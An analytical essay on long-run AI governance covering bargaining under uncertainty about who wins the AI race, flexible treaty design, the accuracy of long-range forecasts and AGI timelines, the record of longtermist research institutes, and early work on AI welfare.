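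Early work can also help people prepare to use AI in governance. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive jobs in the US and Britain couldn't easily use the most powerful AI models, even though the public could. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff before a crisis. AI companies can decide whether their systems should help a politician pursue narrow self-interest or give only advice that benefits society. Researchers can collect data and write well-defined questions for AI systems to work on.

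Most of these arguments support acting early, but that doesn't require answering the hardest questions early. People can ban interstellar probes without a theory of ownership, and provisionally protect an AI system without a theory of consciousness. Measures like these can't wait for better philosophy or better AI, but they make it safer to leave the larger questions until later. The exception is an agreement that people would no longer want to make once they knew more, because waiting could lose the chance to make it.

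### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. Powerful countries are behind a partial veil as long as they don't know who will lead in AI. The US and China might both now prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a gamble on winning everything, but once one of them has won, it will have little reason to share.

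Fin Moorhouse worked through the argument in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026). In his example, the US and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will get a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning. With a deal, they could divide the 10,000 units however they like.

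Moorhouse assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. An even chance of 1 or 10,000 units is then worth the same as a guaranteed 100. A deal that split the 10,000 units evenly would give each side 5,000, which is 50 times as many. If each side first received the 100 units it needed to accept a deal, they would still have 9,800 left to bargain over.

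This surplus shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict. If the US has a probability p of winning, it will accept no less than 10^(4p) units and China no less than 10^(4(1 − p)). Rounded, this gives:

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
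| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

Both sides would accept an equal split only while the chance is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range they could still make a deal, but it would have to favour the stronger side.

Waiting reduces the expected surplus even when the odds are already uneven and the weaker side might hope for them to improve. Suppose the US has a 90% chance today, and in a year both sides will know that it is either 80% or 100%, with equal probability. The surplus would then be about 8,410 or nothing, for an average of about 4,200, compared with 6,020 today. Moorhouse shows that the stronger side may gain from holding out if the surplus is always divided in the same way. But the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now, which can leave both better off.

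All of this depends on both sides being cautious. A leader who cared as much about the last unit as the first would value an even chance of 10,000 units as much as a guaranteed 5,000, and there would be nothing to gain from a deal. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal, but only if it were extreme. If each country thought its own chance of winning was 80%, each would still accept about 1,580 units, and a deal would be easy. If each thought its chance was 95%, together they would demand about 12,600 units, more than the 10,000 available.

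Enforcement seems a much bigger obstacle. A country that gained a decisive advantage could break its promise, and no court or army could stop it. Moorhouse suggests that the two sides could grow in step, each watching the other, so that neither gets far enough ahead to gain by cheating. They could also hand enforcement to AI systems they had built together, or make a shorter deal and renegotiate later. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years. But a stronger party can demand better terms when a deal is renegotiated, and countries might race to be that party. Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but he admits that leaders might find such untested methods too strange to rely on.

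Individuals can also trade on shared uncertainty, but only until everyone knows the answer. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the future is rich and 10 if it isn't, with equal probability. Annie cares only about her average, which is 55. Bob is cautious in the same way as the two countries, so the gamble is worth about 32 guaranteed units to him. If they agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 in a rich future and she will pay him 8 otherwise, Annie's average rises to 66 and Bob's position becomes worth about 35.5 guaranteed units. People could also bet on which theory of consciousness holds up, with an AI system as judge, so that the people who would do most with the money if a given theory is right have more of it in that case.

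The obvious danger is that people will sign away enormous wealth before they understand what it is. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse proposes several safeguards:

- Only people who could show that they understood a deal would be able to make it.
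- A judge, perhaps with help from AI, could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time.
- Nobody could commit more than a fixed part of their future resources, such as 10%.
- Rules would limit what people could do with the resources they won, for instance by forbidding weapons.

The cap is the simplest of these and probably the most reliable, because nobody has to judge whether a person or a deal is wise. But it would fit poorly with the agreement Moorhouse considers most promising, in which two great powers share nearly everything. He would start with a few of the most promising and robust deals and gradually allow others.

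The chance to act may be passing faster in space than elsewhere. In a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals could still jam satellites or attack launch sites, so this wouldn't give the US a 99% chance of controlling space. Parrack also expected the US to refrain from using such dominance. But the US will offer less in return for a promise to share as it becomes more confident of its lead.

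### Agreements for an unfamiliar world

Two countries that wanted to share the future equally would still have to write down what they were sharing. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools for this situation, O'Keefe distinguishes three difficulties. The parties may know the possible outcomes but not which will happen. They may not know all the possible outcomes. Or the world may become so unfamiliar that the terms of their agreement no longer make sense.

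People routinely deal with the first difficulty by writing a separate term for each outcome, but the other two are worse. O'Keefe gives the example of someone who takes out a long lease on a neon sign before war brings a ban on lights at night. The renter would have signed a different lease if anyone had thought of this possibility. Similarly, two countries might carefully divide the asteroids between them and then discover that something their treaty never mentions is far more valuable. This problem doesn't come up in Moorhouse's example because he measures everything in "units".

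O'Keefe proposes that parties agree now to accept certain later decisions, within limits they also set now. Existing law offers several ways to do this. A contract can use a broad standard, such as "reasonable", instead of an exact rule. It can give one party an option to accept an offer later, require the parties to renegotiate under certain conditions, or send disputes to a third party whose ruling is final. Courts also sometimes release people from a contract when circumstances have changed dramatically. Using such methods, two countries might promise each other an equal share of whatever turns out to be most valuable, and name a body to decide what that is.

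Flexibility can also weaken an agreement just when it is needed. A reader of the report worried that if one group became dramatically more powerful, a contract that was easier to change would make it harder to hold that group to its earlier promises. O'Keefe answered that the parties would be settling details they had left open, not changing the contract. But he accepted that a powerful party might exploit the flexibility, and that in some cases the risk would be too great. These tools also mostly come from systems with courts, and great powers can ignore courts.

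Detailed work on how to divide space may be wasted if nobody can yet describe what a fair agreement would divide, which gives some support to postponing it. The commitment to share and the choice of who will settle the details can't be postponed in the same way, because both depend on the parties not yet knowing who will be stronger.

### A test for a particular question

Someone deciding whether to work on a question now can start with the date of the decision that depends on it. The answer has to be ready well before then, because negotiating a treaty, passing a law or training staff takes time. If a decision is due in 2035 and needs five years of negotiation, researchers have until 2030.

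It also matters whether people could reverse the decision. If they could, a rough answer may do for now, and later researchers can correct it. If they couldn't, it may be worth looking for a way to delay the decision, and a good answer is worth much more if no delay is possible.

The decision also depends on how long the research will take and whether more researchers would speed it up. Some ideas need years of thought however many people are available. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord described how the US and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of nuclear bombers they had. Eventually someone thought of cutting the planes in half with a huge circular saw, where the other side's spy planes could see. Ord thought people come up with ideas like that only after working on a problem for quite a long time.

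Finally, much better help may arrive before the answer is needed. Ord's rule gives a first guess at how much the chance of this should reduce the effort spent on a question. If the chance is 80%, the question should get about a fifth of the work that an equally important question would get if no help were coming. The fraction should be higher if early work would do an unusual amount of good in the case where help doesn't arrive, and lower if it would do little in that case.

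Rough answers for four decisions might look like this:

| Decision | When it falls | Whether people could reverse it | How long useful research takes | Chance of much better help in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for mining the Moon | Perhaps 2027 | Possibly, but the last major space treaty has lasted almost 60 years | Months to a few years | Low |
| Whether to ban legal personhood for AI systems | Now, in some US states | Yes, though repeal can be difficult | Months | Low |
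| How to divide other solar systems | After the early period, unless someone launches probes sooner | Perhaps not after a launch | Unknown | Fairly high |
| Who controls a superintelligence project | Before the project succeeds | Perhaps not afterwards | Probably years | Uncertain |

Researchers could reasonably start on the first two now. For other solar systems, they might put most of their effort into delaying a launch and less into working out how to divide the systems, in case help never comes. The superintelligence project is the most awkward case, because the AI system best able to advise on who should control the project may be the one it has just built. Whoever controls the project by then could decide which questions to ask that system.

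## How well the relevant future can be foreseen

Judging whether AI's help will arrive in time requires a rough idea of when AI will be able to give it. The answer to a governance question may also depend on forecasts. Someone designing rules for a world with superintelligence needs to know something about that world, such as how many countries will have the technology and how suddenly it will arrive. People disagree about how much of this the designer needs to know and how much can be known.

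Forecasts become less accurate as they reach further ahead, even over the short periods researchers have studied. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* gives this as a reason for pessimism about predicting the far future, and therefore about influencing it predictably. An optimist can accept this and still think many good rules don't depend on long-range forecasts.

### When an answer depends on a forecast

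Deciding whether to pause frontier AI development now requires a forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI able to replace human AI researchers is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or substantially slow down. If such AI were 25 years away, the case for pausing today would be much weaker.

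People can agree that independent auditors should check the most advanced AI systems even when they disagree about how AI will develop. In late 2025, two groups with different forecasts wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. One expected AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, and the other expected gradual change like that brought by electricity. Both supported audits, whistleblower protection, and more technical expertise in government, and they saw many such measures as "sensible in any possible future world".

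They also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. About a year later, two of them, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, were among the forecasters who gave very similar AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The failure of that shared forecast gives neither group a reason to drop the audits.

Many questions fall between these two. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and prevents 100 units of harm if superhuman AI arrives within two years. It is worth adopting if the chance of such an arrival is above 1%. A pause that costs 40 units and prevents the same harm is worth it only if the chance is above 40%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% should agree about the first measure and disagree about the pause. A better forecast helps decide whether to adopt a measure only when plausible forecasts fall on both sides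 of that measure's threshold.

People also need less foresight if they can change course. Intelsat's members, for example, didn't have to predict the satellite industry of the 1970s, because they had agreed to renegotiate. *Prediction*, an economics working paper, models someone who keeps adjusting to a changing environment. In this model, short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even when adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. Long-range forecasts matter most for decisions that can't be reversed, such as sending probes to other solar systems.

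### Why old forecasts teach so little

In 2019, Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts looking ten or more years ahead had been. He looked for studies that had checked large collections of these forecasts, and commissioned a new study meant to cover at least 400 forecasts. His review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives seven reasons why he learned little.

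Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that there would be a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This could describe the internet, but the date's accuracy depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Other forecasts were precise but difficult to check. One from 1967 was that the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

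Forecasters also rarely put a number on their confidence. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. There was usually no baseline either, so nobody could tell how difficult the predictions had been. Anyone can get a perfect record by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Comparing the forecasts with a poll of educated people at the time, or with an extrapolation of existing trends, would have shown whether the forecasters' effort added anything.

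Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies ever went back to check them. The studies rarely assigned methods at random, so when one method did better than another, it was hard to say why.

His last reason was that past forecasts might differ too much from a funder's own. Open Philanthropy's staff usually wrote theirs quickly and imprecisely, often without a base rate (a record of how often similar things had happened before). Governance researchers have the same difficulty. For instance, a prediction that AI will concentrate power needs a measure of power and a date before anyone can score it, and there is no obvious set of similar past cases.

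Muehlhauser's review shows that in 2019 there was hardly any good evidence on whether long-range forecasts are good or bad, so it isn't evidence against them. People on both sides mostly relied on a few striking successes or failures.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Better evidence came from a set of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, which took until 2022 to come due. He and his co-authors scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024).

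In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would break away. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters were experts on nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine of the 1997 group were experts on borders, secession or civil war.

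Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

They also scored two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every candidate the same probability, equal to how often change actually occurred over that period. This second rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

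| Forecast | No change | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

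The nuclear experts did well. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only candidates that became declared nuclear powers. Over 25 years, the experts gave these changes an average probability of 72%, and gave 9% to changes that didn't happen. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts were also wrong less often when they gave a change more than a 50% chance, at 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, adds that the experts' lead was larger for longer-range forecasts.

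Borders were much harder to forecast than nuclear weapons. Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with time, and the experts did no better than anyone else. At 25 years, both groups were only slightly more accurate than the second rule. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On these projections, both groups' border forecasts would be no better than always forecasting 50% soon after 50 years. The nuclear experts would still do better than that after a century, although scores from 25 years are weak evidence about the following 75.

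Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the engineering needed for a bomb is well understood, while the causes of secession aren't. A few questions might be enough to predict who will build one, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it thinks its existence is under threat. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

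This is real but limited evidence of foresight. Three countries account for all the nuclear changes. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a chance of success, and they accept that the period was fairly calm. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, which makes the experts' success more impressive.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the first ten years, nuclear experts said 5% on average and non-experts 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. This single outcome is therefore very weak evidence of which group understood the risk better. Longer records help little. An annual risk of 1% adds up to a 63% chance over a century, and an annual risk of 0.1% to about 10%, but the chance of 25 years without an attack is 78% under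 the first and 98% under the second, so 25 such years would barely favour the lower estimate. Long-run governance is largely about events like this, which are rare or have never happened.

### The existential risk tournament

Another test covers topics closer to AI governance, but over a much shorter period. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to predict threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

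Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

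They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting it to progress faster than it did. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters can't correct their errors just by assuming that all technology will progress faster than they think.

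Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

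The most disappointing result for long-run governance is that the tournament didn't show whose forecasts of long-run risk to trust. The experts were more worried about long-run threats than the superforecasters were, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups had four months and a financial or other incentive to persuade each other, but neither moved much. Short-run accuracy didn't favor either view, since its correlations with the long-run forecasts were all close to zero.

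### How far apart AI forecasts are

Forecasts of AI now differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

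The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2047.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good at research that an AI company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

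These dates are for different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to do only one kind of work, and a company could have one without telling anyone. The panel's AGI has to master every kind of office work, be sold for no more than a set price, and convince most of the panel. AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still need many years to meet those conditions.

The definitions don't explain the whole gap, though. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher standard of ability than the panel's. Yet the panel's median figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25).

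The panel also answered six months earlier, and one of its forecasts soon looked too slow. The evaluation group METR measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. The panel's median forecast was that AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could do virtually everything people can was 2028 when the group published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, and 2030 by that November. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress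 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened the forecasts again, moving Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. METR then published estimates of progress at the AI company Anthropic that, by the group's calculation, implied that speedup.

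Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group has been unusually open about its mistakes. But anyone who planned a five-year research programme around one of its forecast dates would have had to rethink the plan several times in under two years.

### Predicting events and predicting the effects of rules

Governance researchers can probably rely on forecasts for some background facts. Which countries could make advanced AI chips in ten years is more like the nuclear question than the border question, because chip factories need specialised equipment and take years to build, so an expert's opinion should help somewhat. Whether a coalition of democracies would hold together for 25 years is more like the border question, and a specialist's confidence may add little. In both cases it makes sense to average several people's forecasts and compare the result with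 the current trend.

Researchers would do better to prepare answers that work whether powerful AI arrives early or late. Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project partly does this, since its deadline for permanent arrangements depends in part on when AGI arrives. Its members wouldn't have to predict the date, but they would have to recognise AGI when it came, and they might argue about that too. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by letting a majority of its panel decide, and a treaty could also name a panel to do this.

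But the forecasters in all these studies were mostly predicting whether or when something would happen. Someone designing a rule has to predict what will happen if people adopt it and if they don't, and only one of those forecasts can be checked. A person with a good record on nuclear tests or AI benchmarks may therefore still be unable to predict what licensing AI developers would do. Poor forecasts about borders don't show that nobody can predict this, because a researcher may know that audits expose certain faults without knowing which country will lead in AI. Tetlock's nuclear forecasters could also draw on half a century of experience with nuclear weapons, whereas no government has yet dealt with superintelligence.

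Some of the hardest questions are about what should happen, which forecasts alone can't settle. Even if we knew exactly when the first probe would reach another solar system, who had launched it and what it would find, we would still have to decide who should own that system.

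## What two decades of research on these questions have produced

If forecasts can't settle a question like that, perhaps research in philosophy, law and strategy can. Some people have worked on such questions full time since 2005, when Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Most of those who have assessed this work did some of it themselves or helped to fund it, and they still disagree about how good it is.

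### The search for major insights

Max Daniel (2020), in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, asked other researchers what the field had discovered since 2015. (Global priorities research asks how people can do the most good, and overlaps heavily with macrostrategy.) An insight had to be new to the world, so spreading an older idea didn't count. To show how major it had to be, he gave three examples from before 2015:

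- Longtermism itself.
- Humanity is more likely to go extinct through its own actions than through natural causes.
- AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and the results may not be close to the best possible by default.

He thought the "unilateralist's curse" was borderline. This problem arises when any one of several well-meaning groups can take a risky step that affects everyone. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous discovery safe to publish. If they judge independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will publish it.

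Tobias Baumann answered that nothing since 2015 had met the bar. He still thought the field had made significant progress, mostly by finding smaller insights and by improving and spreading older ideas. Researchers were taking more causes seriously, including space governance, and no longer relied so heavily on one picture of how AI might go wrong. He considered that last change major, but it wasn't a single insight, and many of the criticisms behind it dated from before 2015.

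One of the strongest candidates was patient philanthropy, the idea that some donors should invest their money and give it away much later. Baumann pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson had written about this in 2011 and that Benjamin Franklin had arguably done it in 1790. Another respondent traced the underlying theory to 1928 but credited Philip Trammell with a new argument. Interest rates are higher when people would rather have money now than later, so a donor without that preference can gain by waiting.

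Carl Shulman, a researcher who has often worked with Bostrom, replied that people had discussed this for years. When Trammell asked where, Shulman cited a blog post that made a related point and recalled private conversations, while Cotton-Barratt remembered hearing the argument at a weekend event in about 2014. Trammell asked them to publish any other old insights so that people who hadn't been there wouldn't have to rediscover them. Researchers struggle to build on one another's work when some of it exists only in a few people's memories.

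Cotton-Barratt also warned that an idea might begin as a joke and take years to be accepted, so someone inquiring in 2020 could easily miss an idea from 2018. Daniel agreed that the lag could be several years. He added that a few academic papers gain wide recognition only after decades, including a now famous 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein and two colleagues.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who answered similar questions separately, didn't think progress had to mean major insights. Early researchers had found several because the questions were new. She listed later work that helped her decide where Open Philanthropy should direct its money, such as analyses of when advanced AI might arrive and how suddenly, although none of it gave definitive answers. She thought progress had probably been pretty good considering how little anyone had invested, but she was very unsure how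 much to expect. She wanted the world to invest much more, and thought this wasn't happening in large part because the questions were poorly scoped, which made it hard for many new people to start quickly.

Stefan Schubert suggested that the lack of recent insights reflected well on the early researchers, who had quickly found most of the important ones. If he is right, further progress will be harder, and the next million dollars of research funding will produce less than the last million did.

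In November 2020, Daniel concluded that no single insight had met his standard. Others had persuaded him that the standard might be unreasonable, since nearly every advance in any field has some precursor. He still thought the record was a little worse than he would expect of a young field, but said he could easily be convinced that he had expected too much. A commenter suggested that these researchers probably had less training than researchers in most academic fields. If so, a disappointing record might have more to do with the researchers than with the questions.

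Daniel's remedy was to make the field more like academia, with more specialists and a clearer division of labour. He would rather have ten thorough studies of narrow questions than ten shallow attempts at a big one, even if eight of the narrow studies proved useless. One paper he admired modelled how economic growth affects existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. The paper didn't change his mind about whether faster growth would be good, but he thought he would be in a great position to do so after 10 to 100 papers like it. With only dozens of people in the field, producing that many papers on even one question could take a long time.

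### Few surprises in a book of essays

A later search had a similar result. *Essays on Longtermism* is a 2025 collection edited by three researchers from the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre. One reader took the role of a junior adviser to the head of a large longtermist organisation and searched the collection for new claims that could significantly change what the organisation does. The reader read some essays in full and parts of the others, and found surprisingly few such claims. Some essays restated well-known ideas. Others started from different moral or factual assumptions, or were interesting but had little practical use.

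One of the essays the reader liked is directly about long-run governance. It proposes an endless chain of citizens' assemblies, each of which would judge how well earlier ones had served the future and reward their members accordingly. The reader worried that every assembly would reward its predecessors generously and trust its successors to do the same. The reader also saw little chance that any government would set up such a chain in the next few decades. The proposal was new and had a definite flaw for someone to work on, which is some progress, but it didn't meet the bar.

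The reader thought the best explanation for the shortage of new ideas was that books like this exist mainly to make a subject respectable in universities. Another explanation was that new ideas usually appear first in blog posts and working papers. The more worrying possibility was that longtermist ideas are getting harder to find, but one book is weak evidence of that. Someone who replied thought ideas had become harder to find since about 2017, though they didn't base this on the collection. They also thought people overrated grand ideas compared with facts about the present world that show how to act on those ideas. The reader agreed that empirical work might still turn up important surprises.

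This test was stricter than it looks because the reader generally counted an essay as irrelevant if it challenged the reader's own assumptions. The collection could therefore hardly have shown that those assumptions were wrong, which might have been the most useful discovery of all. Even people who share most of their outlook disagree about what counts as a new idea. The reader listed patient philanthropy among the ideas that would have been new enough, while several of Daniel's respondents had ruled it out as too old.

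### The case for a good record

The most favourable account is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked at the institute for most of its existence, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He says the institute's deliberate method was to look for a neglected topic, show that people could make some progress on it, attract researchers, and move on once others had taken over.

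This worked well for AI governance. Dafoe set up a programme at the institute in 2017 and published his research agenda the following year. The programme became the institute's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and is now one of many organisations in the field. Its researchers proposed a "windfall clause", a way for AI companies to commit to sharing extreme profits widely. Sandberg calls the proposal influential but doesn't mention any company adopting it.

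Some of the institute's research also strengthened older ideas. By 2015, people in the field already believed that natural causes were a smaller threat than human actions. In 2019, three researchers used the fossil record and humanity's long survival to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk. If nature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The researchers also had to allow for the fact that only survivors can do this calculation. This wouldn't count as a new insight in Daniel's inquiry, but it gives governments better evidence for deciding which risks to prepare for.

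Work on other topics was less conclusive. The institute spent several years on the ethics of enhancing people, for example with drugs or genetic selection that might make them more intelligent. It published widely cited papers and then largely moved on, partly because AI and existential risk seemed more urgent. By then, Sandberg writes, the academic debate had settled into "a number of relatively fixed positions" rather than a consensus. Research on who should own other solar systems could easily end the same way.

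80,000 Hours also thinks macrostrategy has been influential. It credits researchers exploring big questions with drawing attention to future generations, wild animal welfare and the possibility that AI systems matter morally, and notes that few people saw such work as relevant to policy at the time. But 80,000 Hours recommends this career to suitable readers, and it picked successes as its examples. A list of questions that researchers worked on for years without changing anything would be just as informative, but nobody seems to have made one.

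Research has also covered some questions more than others. The Global Priorities Institute lists about 40 publications on the ethics of future generations and related topics, but only six on political philosophy. One of the six, on reforming institutions to represent the long term, is close to long-run governance. Most of the institute's philosophers worked much more on what would be good for the future than on who should have the power to decide.

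### Why the institutes closed

There is little evidence that these institutes closed because their research was getting nowhere. If they had, that would be a bad sign for progress on the questions. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring or raising money in 2020, announced in late 2023 that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty.

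Sandberg gives the same account in more detail. The faculty's limits on hiring left much of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 unspent. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took as much work as reading and writing 308 emails, after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also blames the institute for neglecting university politics, badly misjudging some of its messages to colleagues, and keeping an informal structure for too long as it grew.

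*The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the faculty didn't make its reasons public. In a forum thread titled *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a contributor to an earlier review of the institute's position described its relationship with the university as already "highly dysfunctional" before Bostrom's personal controversies. Another commenter sympathised with Oxford. This evidence doesn't settle whether Oxford thought the research had failed.

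The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. The institute's account of its history includes no reason for the closure. Some of this work may continue at LSE, which has announced a new Global Priorities Research Group.

A smaller closure is more relevant to tractability. In 2025, Coefficient Giving wound down a team meant to help it compare causes within its work on global catastrophes. The team's last leader said it had never really found its role. The grantmakers it was supposed to help knew more about their own areas, and the funder's leadership didn't think it was on track to answer their most important questions about strategy and research. This is evidence that a general research team can struggle to be useful even inside the organisation that needs the answers. It may not show that the questions are intractable, since leadership was still considering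 other ways to answer them.

Two decades of research sounds like more work than it was. The Future of Humanity Institute began with a few paid researchers and had about 40 staff at its peak, so its 19 years of work came to less than 760 person-years. Even if all of that had gone into a single question without success, the question might still be solvable. In the earlier example, a question's chance of being solvable started at 50% and was still about a third after 1,000 failed researcher-years. The institute actually divided its time among dozens of questions, and many of its staff didn't work on governance.

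### AI welfare, from papers to companies

Work on the moral standing of AI systems is one of the field's best claims to success. Shulman and Bostrom, among others, took seriously the idea that AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and treated it as a practical problem when few others did. 80,000 Hours credits them with pioneering the idea, which is a little strong, since science fiction had raised the question long before.

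Sandberg lists the main steps in this research at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2006, Bostrom asked what happens to experience when a computer runs the same conscious program more than once, and concluded that the answer depends on how the copies run. In 2021, he and Shulman published *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which discusses minds that might benefit far more than people do from the same resources, or whose interests might count for more. Their 2022 paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, sets out provisional positions on subjects ranging from consciousness to security and political manipulation.

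The institute also started a programme on digital minds, led by the philosopher Robert Long. In 2023, Long, Patrick Butlin and many colleagues proposed assessing AI systems by comparing them in detail with the best-supported neuroscientific theories of consciousness, and they did this for existing systems. The next year, Long, Butlin and eight others wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. By then Butlin was at the Global Priorities Institute, whose publication list includes about 15 works on digital minds, all from 2024 or later.

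Because of these papers, people can now ask whether a particular system has a feature that a particular theory requires, and two people who disagree about the theory may still agree about the system. The papers also exposed problems specific to governance. Someone drafting a law on AI personhood in 2006 might never have thought, for example, that giving each mind one vote makes little sense if a company can make a million copies of a mind before an election.

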